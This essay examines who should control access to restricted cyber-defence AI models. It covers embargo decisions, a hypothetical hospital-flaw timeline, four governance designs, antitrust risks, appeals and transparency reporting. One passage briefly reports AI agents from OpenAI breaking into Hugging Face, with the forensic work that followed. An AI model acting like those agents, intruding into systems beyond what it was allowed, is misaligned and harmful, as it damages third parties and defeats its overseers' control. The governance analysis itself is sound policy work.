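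A duty officer, one person on call with authority to decide, can act at night without gathering a committee, but may act on weak evidence. Chainguard's early release shows this risk, although its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, made the decision. Lorenc says he decided after talking to several researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports of attacks Lorenc relied on do not hold up. Fastly's *PHP2Shell: Why Coordinated Disclosure Matters* adds that an early fix can reveal the flaw to attackers while everyone else is still waiting for a patch.

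Lorenc's decision to break the embargo is partly defensible. Fastly saw scanning tools almost four hours before his release, and Amazon later reported an attempted attack on 17 October, though nobody knows whether it would have worked. He had a reasonable argument if attempts were enough to justify breaking the embargo, but he acted too early if it took a successful attack. A duty officer needs to know which standard applies before having to make such a decision.

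Provisional admission gives an applicant limited access while staff finish their checks. For example, a hospital supplier might be allowed to scan only its own code for two weeks. If the developer has misjudged the applicant, it can close the account but cannot retrieve an exploit that somebody has already copied. Starting everyone at a restricted tier, such as Anthropic's Defense Access, reduces this risk.

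Automatic warnings must be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Based on VulnCheck's figures, a warning for every published flaw would mean about 310 a day, while limiting warnings to flaws with known attacks would mean about four. False alarms are the main danger. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both reported successful PHP2Shell attacks and then retracted the claims, so a system that relied on a single company's word could have issued two false warnings. Requiring two independent observations would help, but it would take some time.

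Alarms can disrupt services even when the flaw is real. The Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline over PHP2Shell, but three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The precautions may have prevented others, though ITPro's experts mostly attribute the low number to the difficulty of the attack.

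Rehearsals can find an outdated phone number or a missing deputy before an emergency, but they can also teach people to follow a script that doesn't fit. Australia's cyber agency, for example, took down its own website, which carried its advice on the emergency. Rehearsals also tend to leave out people who receive warnings indirectly. A consultant who posted the PHP flaws' numbers online said his contact had told him there was no embargo, because her own contact had told her so. An exercise among the official recipients would not have included him, so each warning should include its embargo terms in case somebody forwards it.

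### A hospital flaw, hour by hour

Suppose an approved security firm uses a restricted model to examine an image archive, the server where a hospital stores its X-rays. The model finds that a malformed request lets an outsider run commands on the server without a password. Four hundred hospitals use the product and have connected it to the internet to exchange images. Two days later, a hospital abroad finds an intruder in its archive.

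In one version, people approve each step as it comes up. In the other, the firm, the supplier and a national cyber agency have already agreed that a duty officer may warn hospitals as soon as two of them independently match an attack to an unpatched flaw. The developer also offers provisional access. All the times are invented except the two days for the supplier's ordinary application, which is Anthropic's target for Defense Access.

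| Hour | Case-by-case approval | Pre-agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model reports the flaw | The model reports the flaw |
| 4 | The firm reproduces it and tells the supplier | The firm reproduces it and tells the supplier and the agency |
| 8 | The supplier starts work on a patch, which will take two weeks | The supplier starts the patch and drafts a notice asking hospitals to disconnect the archive from the internet |
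| 24 | The supplier applies to use the model | The supplier gets provisional access and scans its own code |
| 48 | The hospital abroad reports an intruder | The hospital abroad reports an intruder |
| 51 | The firm notices a resemblance and asks its lawyers whether it may tell the agency | The firm and the agency each match the attack to the flaw |
| 52 | The lawyers are still checking | The duty officer sends the notice |
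| 72 | The supplier gets access to the model and asks everyone to wait for the patch | Hospitals that followed the notice have disconnected their archives |
| 97 | After a series of calls, the agency sends a notice | The supplier updates hospitals on the patch |

The pre-agreed rules bring the warning forward by 45 hours. Whether that helps depends on the probability q that the intruder really used this flaw. Count the cost of disconnecting one archive for those 45 hours as 1 and the cost of a break-in as 100. If all 400 hospitals disconnect, the early notice costs 400. If attackers would otherwise reach one more hospital every three hours, it prevents 15 break-ins, worth 1,500. The notice is worth sending when

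1,500 × q > 400, so q > 27%

If only half the hospitals disconnect, the costs and benefits both fall by half and the threshold stays the same. But attackers can learn from the notice which product to study. If that leads to two extra break-ins among the hospitals that ignored the warning, the cost rises from 200 to 400 while the benefit stays at 750, and the threshold rises to 53%. The duty officer should therefore include as little technical detail as possible in the earliest notice.

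Case-by-case approval works better if the intruder turns out to have used a stolen password, because with two more days to investigate, the agency might discover this and leave 400 archives connected. It also suits decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait better, such as releasing a model's weights or letting a new organisation test attacks on power grids. A temporary disconnection is easier to undo, and hospitals may have only hours to act.

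## Which institution should decide

Rules agreed in advance can bring a warning forward by days. In 2026 the company that had built the model usually wrote these rules, and two critics objected soon after Glasswing's launch. According to The Decoder, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, told POLITICO it was deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. He wanted governments or third parties to be able to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was concerned that a private company controlled models with such far-reaching effects, and called for disclosure rules and oversight. The magazine UN Today criticized Anthropic for deciding who got access without a government mandate or international oversight.

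They all wanted somebody outside the company to have a say, but that could mean a regulator, an independent body or a group of governments.

### Four designs and their advocates

Most proposals use one of four designs or combine them. The developer column below describes current practice for most applicants. No published proposal specifies every detail of the other three designs, so some entries are based on how similar institutions usually work.

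| | Developer decides | Government agency approves | Independent body decides | Allied governments share a scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | The developer's own staff | Officials, with technical testers | Developers, suppliers, maintainers, infrastructure operators and officials, under a separate board | Officials from each country's cyber agency |
| Who may use the model | Chooses each user | Approves users or the developer's list | Sets criteria and rules on hard cases | Reserves places for each country's defenders |
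| Who may see findings | Sets terms by contract | Controls only what it receives | Sets sharing rules for members | Shares warnings between agencies |
| Who settles disputes | The developer, within the law | The agency, then the courts | A panel whose rulings bind members | The governments together |
| Source of authority | Ownership and contracts | A statute | Contracts that developers sign | A treaty or written agreement |
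| Funding | Revenue | Taxes or fees | Members' fees, with a cap on each share | National contributions |
| Appeal | Apply again | A senior official, then a court | People with no stake in the case | Through the applicant's own government |

Anthropic makes the best case for letting developers decide who gets access. Careful selection of customers has to replace safeguards that Anthropic said in June nobody had yet built. A developer can also open an account, monitor how the customer uses it, and close it the same day.

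In August more than 100 organisations, including the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-powered attacks, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter asked developers to provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", but did not specify how much funding. It also asked governments to coordinate defence and share intelligence.

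In an interview with Fortune, quoted by the software vendor CloudEagle, Bengio called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and said the effort had to be international because attackers would not limit themselves to American targets. *After Mythos*, by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that developers alone should not decide whether to deploy a dangerous model. Even a responsible developer cannot stop rivals from copying its model's abilities.

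The FDA comparison fits the decision to release a model better than the choice of who uses it first. The FDA normally decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and doctors decide which patients get it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, but developers would still choose which defenders get access first.

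The fullest argument for an independent body comes from *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what users may post. The essay points out that every American nuclear utility joined a shared safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against them all. It concludes that self-regulation is more credible when it has:

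- independent assessment by experts
- a cost for companies that stay out
- broad membership
- regulators, insurers or courts to back up its judgements.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue for a shared scheme among allies, citing the June cutoff as their main evidence. They recommend guaranteeing access and having countries pool capability within their region.

Anthropic had already begun to widen access on its own terms. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that before June it had given Mythos Preview to only the US and British governments. It then offered the model to Australia's national security agencies, and reportedly to NATO and ENISA. The wider list of countries includes India and Switzerland, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*, which cites the Financial Times. Neither country has a defence treaty with the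 United States, so a scheme limited to formal allies could exclude defenders that Anthropic had been willing to admit.

### The independent body Anthropic suggested

At the end of its April launch text, Anthropic suggested that in the "medium term" an independent third-party body, bringing together private and public organisations, "might be the ideal home for continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects". It did not say that the body should choose who gets a model, and it proposed no members, budget or date.

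Nobody appears to have built such a body by early December. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program. Two days later it launched its long-term Cyber Mission, which it also ran itself.

Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for coordinating repairs to open-source software, comes closest to an institution that could decide. The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its founders. A shared team checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and works with maintainers on repairs. Every report starts at the highest level of confidentiality, so only the people assigned to the case can see it. If a critical package has no active maintainer, the team plans to release the patch itself. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding.

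Akrites decides who sees some findings, and sometimes who fixes them, but not who may use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic and OpenAI are both members, which resolves one doubt about the independent design by showing that they will join the same body. However, they give up less by sharing bug reports than they would by letting outsiders choose their customers.

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests ways to get AI developers to accept more oversight. The oversight body would need its own board, money and decision-making process, so that OpenAI would not be submitting to a competitor. Cloud companies could refuse to host models from developers that did not join. If a developer publicly promised to follow the rules and then broke them, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat that as deception under existing law. The essay cites an online advertising group that works this way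 and has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

The essay treats Glasswing mainly as a way to vet a model before release, although the partners' main job was to fix their own software. The essay's plan would need adapting before it could be used to decide whether a lone maintainer should get an exploit-writing tool. Sanctions for broken promises also apply only to developers that have made promises, and a foreign company that releases open weights need not make any.

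### How the smallpox committee works

The World Health Organization (WHO) has for decades controlled access to the smallpox virus, which is more dangerous than an AI model. After the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, governments consolidated the known samples in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Since 1999 a WHO advisory committee has reviewed research that uses the live virus.

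Scientists submit a proposal, and specialists judge whether the work is essential to public health and whether a safer substitute would do. The committee then advises WHO. The committee meets about once a year and publishes reports of its meetings. Separate WHO teams inspect the two laboratories. WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, decide whether the laboratories may keep the virus.

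This arrangement separates the people who hold the dangerous material from those who judge the applications. An AI body could do the same by leaving the model on the developer's computers and letting outsiders review hard cases. The committee's test of necessity would also work well for AI. Anthropic already applies a similar test by requiring applicants for Specialized Access to explain what they cannot do in the tier below.

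Other parts of the comparison also fail. The committee reviews few projects, whereas an AI body might face thousands of applicants, some of them in the middle of an attack. Rejecting a hospital's software supplier leaves patients exposed now, while rejecting a smallpox project may delay a medicine for a disease nobody has. WHO also doesn't have to worry about commercial favouritism, because neither laboratory sells the virus.

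Substitutes also arrive much faster in AI. Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, and published the work in 2018. This showed that securing the remaining smallpox stocks might not contain the virus forever. But rebuilding horsepox took specialists and a laboratory, whereas anybody with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. WHO also relies on the United States and Russia to cooperate, since it could not take the virus from them. An AI body would depend on developers and their governments in the same way.

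### Conflicts of interest

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were Glasswing launch partners, and all four have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Google develops rival models. If Anthropic refused a cloud company access, that company could reasonably ask whether the decision was based on its code or on its value as a business partner.

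Many of the companies on the list make the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that most of the world uses, so an impartial committee would probably have picked them too. Including Google also counts against the idea that Anthropic simply shut out its rivals. But a biased selection could have produced the same list, and outsiders cannot tell which it was without seeing whom Anthropic refused.

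According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to help choose its board. That may make the board more willing to turn down money, but the trust does not hear complaints from applicants who were refused access.

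Security companies also have a commercial reason to want early access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can test and improve their products with a model that smaller competitors lack, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes partners as "being handed a head start". Membership also helps with marketing. IDM reports that the data-management company Rubrik announced its admission in June, and that its chief executive promised to purge vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. But security companies protect many small organisations, so excluding them would mainly hurt their customers. A better rule would let them use restricted access for defence but bar them from any role in judging rivals' applications.

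Agencies that both defend networks and spy on foreign ones, such as the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate, may prefer that few users have access, since a flaw that nobody else finds stays useful for spying. Giving defense and spying to separate agencies would reduce that temptation, though the defensive agency would lose some knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that evaluations by the Commerce Department's testing centre may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. The centre tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. The article calls for a research capacity outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies.

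### What competition law says

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that Glasswing risks breaking it in two ways:

- **Sharing information.** About 40 powerful companies exchange technical data and best practices in private. The Justice Department has made clear that such exchanges can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price, because they can help companies coordinate.
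- **Excluding rivals.** If members collectively keep the model from competitors, a court could treat this as a group boycott, and courts condemn some boycotts without weighing the benefits. Google could repair its browser while its rivals waited, and then gain customers when attackers obtained similar models.

She also suspects that developers may be exaggerating the danger. OpenAI at first withheld a much weaker model, GPT-2, as too dangerous, and the harm it feared did not appear on a large scale after release.

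Anthropic has a good reply to the boycott claim. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, and the public record suggests that Anthropic made this choice alone. Its contracts with 50 partners do not show that the partners agreed with one another to exclude anyone. The case against Anthropic would look much stronger if, for example, CrowdStrike had joined on condition that Anthropic keep smaller security companies out, but Singh presents no evidence of that.

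Her browser example is also out of date, since Mozilla soon began using the model to repair Firefox, and Anthropic later loosened the sharing terms and admitted more organisations. As long as the 2015 information-sharing law remains in force, its antitrust protection covers members that exchange details of flaws, but not members that use the same meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers.

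A single company can break a separate part of the Act by unlawfully gaining or keeping a monopoly. That would be hard to prove against Anthropic now that OpenAI offers vetted defenders a comparable model. European law also restricts agreements between companies and abuses by a dominant company.

Singh's remedy, a business review letter from the Justice Department, is sensible even if Glasswing is legal. A company can request the letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned collaboration. In its review, the department could examine how long members have exclusive access, limit what they may exchange and check that they use the model only for security. It issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter makes a later lawsuit less likely but does not prevent one.

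An independent body would face a greater legal risk than a developer acting alone, because its members would jointly make decisions about their competitors. The plan for the largest cloud companies to shut out non-members needs particular care, because a refusal that each company decides on separately is much safer than one they agree on together. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* itself warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel that makes competitors beg for licences.

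Fair procedure reduces this risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wire connections to two Dallas securities firms without giving the firms notice, reasons or a hearing. A 1985 ruling made clear that a lack of such procedures does not by itself make an exclusion illegal. But an independent body that gives reasons and hears appeals would be easier to defend in court and fairer to the people it refuses.

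The Sherman Act does not apply to a federal agency that makes the decision itself. The agency could still favour some companies, but their competitors would have to challenge this through Congress or under other laws.

### Appeals against a refusal

A refused applicant can currently do little except apply to Anthropic again. Anthropic says that an organisation that applies for Red Team or Specialized Access but qualifies only for a lower tier gets the lower tier while it waits. This reduces the harm from a mistaken decision, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

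OpenAI's process sometimes gives applicants less recourse. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complains that the programme rejected him although he had passed its identity check. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher said a colleague on the same team had got through after a few tries on different devices, which suggests a technical fault. Support later moved the case to a private ticket. The case shows that a programme with objective criteria can refuse somebody without giving a reason, though one customer's account does not show how common this is.

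A government decision offers more formal rights, mainly to developers. If the Commerce Department refuses a company an export licence, the company has 45 days to appeal to a senior official there. Suing is harder because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies. If Commerce blocks Anthropic from serving a French waterworks, the waterworks depends on Anthropic to appeal, because Anthropic is the licence applicant.

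A good appeal process would be simple. Applicants who are refused access should get a reason, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and a date for the answer. One panel could serve every developer, so a researcher rejected by two companies would not have to learn two systems. If a refusal is based on secret intelligence, a panel member with a security clearance could review the intelligence and tell the applicant only the outcome of the appeal.

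During an attack, even a two-day review is too slow. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, closed AI tools blocked the forensic work needed to contain the agents. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026).

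NVIDIA and 26 other founding members then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that security should not depend on a few closed systems. Six of the founders were also Glasswing launch partners. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it makes chips that many open models run on. The incident is still a good argument for keeping an open model ready, because a defender who can run one doesn't need a gatekeeper's permission. It doesn't show that developers should give everybody the strongest model, since attackers would get it too.

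### How the designs compare

**Speed.** Developers are usually the fastest at admitting users, and agencies can be just as fast at cutting them off. The June directive frustrated many customers in the security and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An independent body would be quick enough with full-time staff, but not if a committee of busy executives had to approve each case. A group of governments would probably be the slowest, except for places it had reserved in advance.

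**Expertise.** Developers know most about what their models can do, but a national cyber agency or an industry group is a better judge of a waterworks in another country. The independent design can bring these experts together if its members lend it skilled staff. Allied governments could also share expertise, for instance by relying on Britain's testers instead of each building a full institute.

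Every additional institution that receives an application is another place it could leak from. But an institution can decide whether a hospital supplier may use a model with information about the supplier's staff and security, without details of any unpatched flaw. An independent body could therefore control access without storing findings. When it had to settle a dispute about a flaw, it could follow Akrites' practice of showing the details only to the people on that case.

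**Fairness to outsiders.** All four designs can leave out people who have no say in decisions. Developers may overlook those who bring in little revenue, and a national agency may overlook foreigners. An allied scheme could leave out most poorer countries, the problem Bengio raised. An independent body has the best chance of including small hospitals and volunteer maintainers, but only if it pays for their time. Otherwise, a maintainer with a free evening cannot compete with a large company's full-time representative.

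**Accountability.** A government agency should be the most accountable option, because voters can remove its political leaders and judges can review at least some of its decisions. Secrecy removes much of that advantage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving from open politics into national security. Developers answer mainly to owners and customers. An independent body would answer to its board and be bound by its contracts. If allied governments decided jointly, each could blame the others for a refusal.

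These differences are a reason to divide the work. Developers should keep admitting ordinary applicants, because they can do it quickly. An independent body should set the minimum criteria, audit a sample of decisions and hear appeals, because developers have too much commercial interest in the results. Governments should be able to block a release or a particular user for security reasons, but only under a statute that requires a deadline, reasons and review. Allies should negotiate guarantees that an emergency order will not cut off their hospitals and power companies.

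Neither the tool's developer nor an agency should be able to stop a user from privately reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer, because the maintainer can repair it.

This arrangement would work only if the main developers accepted outside rulings about their customers, which none has done so far. It would also fail if governments used a broad security exception whenever they disliked a decision. Until a statute sets limits, an independent body could publish appeals and embarrass a developer, but it could not overrule Commerce.

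### What every design could publish

Under any of the four designs, the institution that decides could show how it treats applicants without revealing any security flaws. Anthropic already publishes detailed criteria and target times for two of its three tiers, but it does not publish how many people apply, how many it refuses or how long applicants actually wait.

Lists of members would not fill that gap. Suppose a programme reports these invented figures:

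| | Applied | Admitted | Median wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 40 | 36 | 3 days |
| Small water utilities | 400 | 60 | 45 days |

If a programme admitted 60 of the 400 utilities and 36 of the 40 banks that applied, its membership list would seem to favour utilities, even though it accepted only 15% of them and 90% of the banks. The difference could have a good explanation, such as poor login security at many utilities, so the programme should publish its reasons for rejection in broad categories, along with its admission rates. The categories could include failed identity checks, weak security, no need for the requested tier, lack of capacity and a government objection. An impostor would learn little from them beyond what the published criteria already reveal.

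A programme should include applicants who are still waiting when it reports waiting times. If it counts only finished cases, it can look fast by leaving the difficult ones undecided. It should also report how many successful applicants are investors, large customers or competitors, and how often a government asked it to refuse or delay an applicant. For a tier with few applicants, it could publish yearly ranges, such as "fewer than ten", so that nobody can identify them.

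Attackers may target named participants, so the case for keeping names private is stronger than the case for hiding participants' countries, as Anthropic did in June. The Financial Times published most of the countries anyway, and the Australian Signals Directorate confirmed that its government was included.
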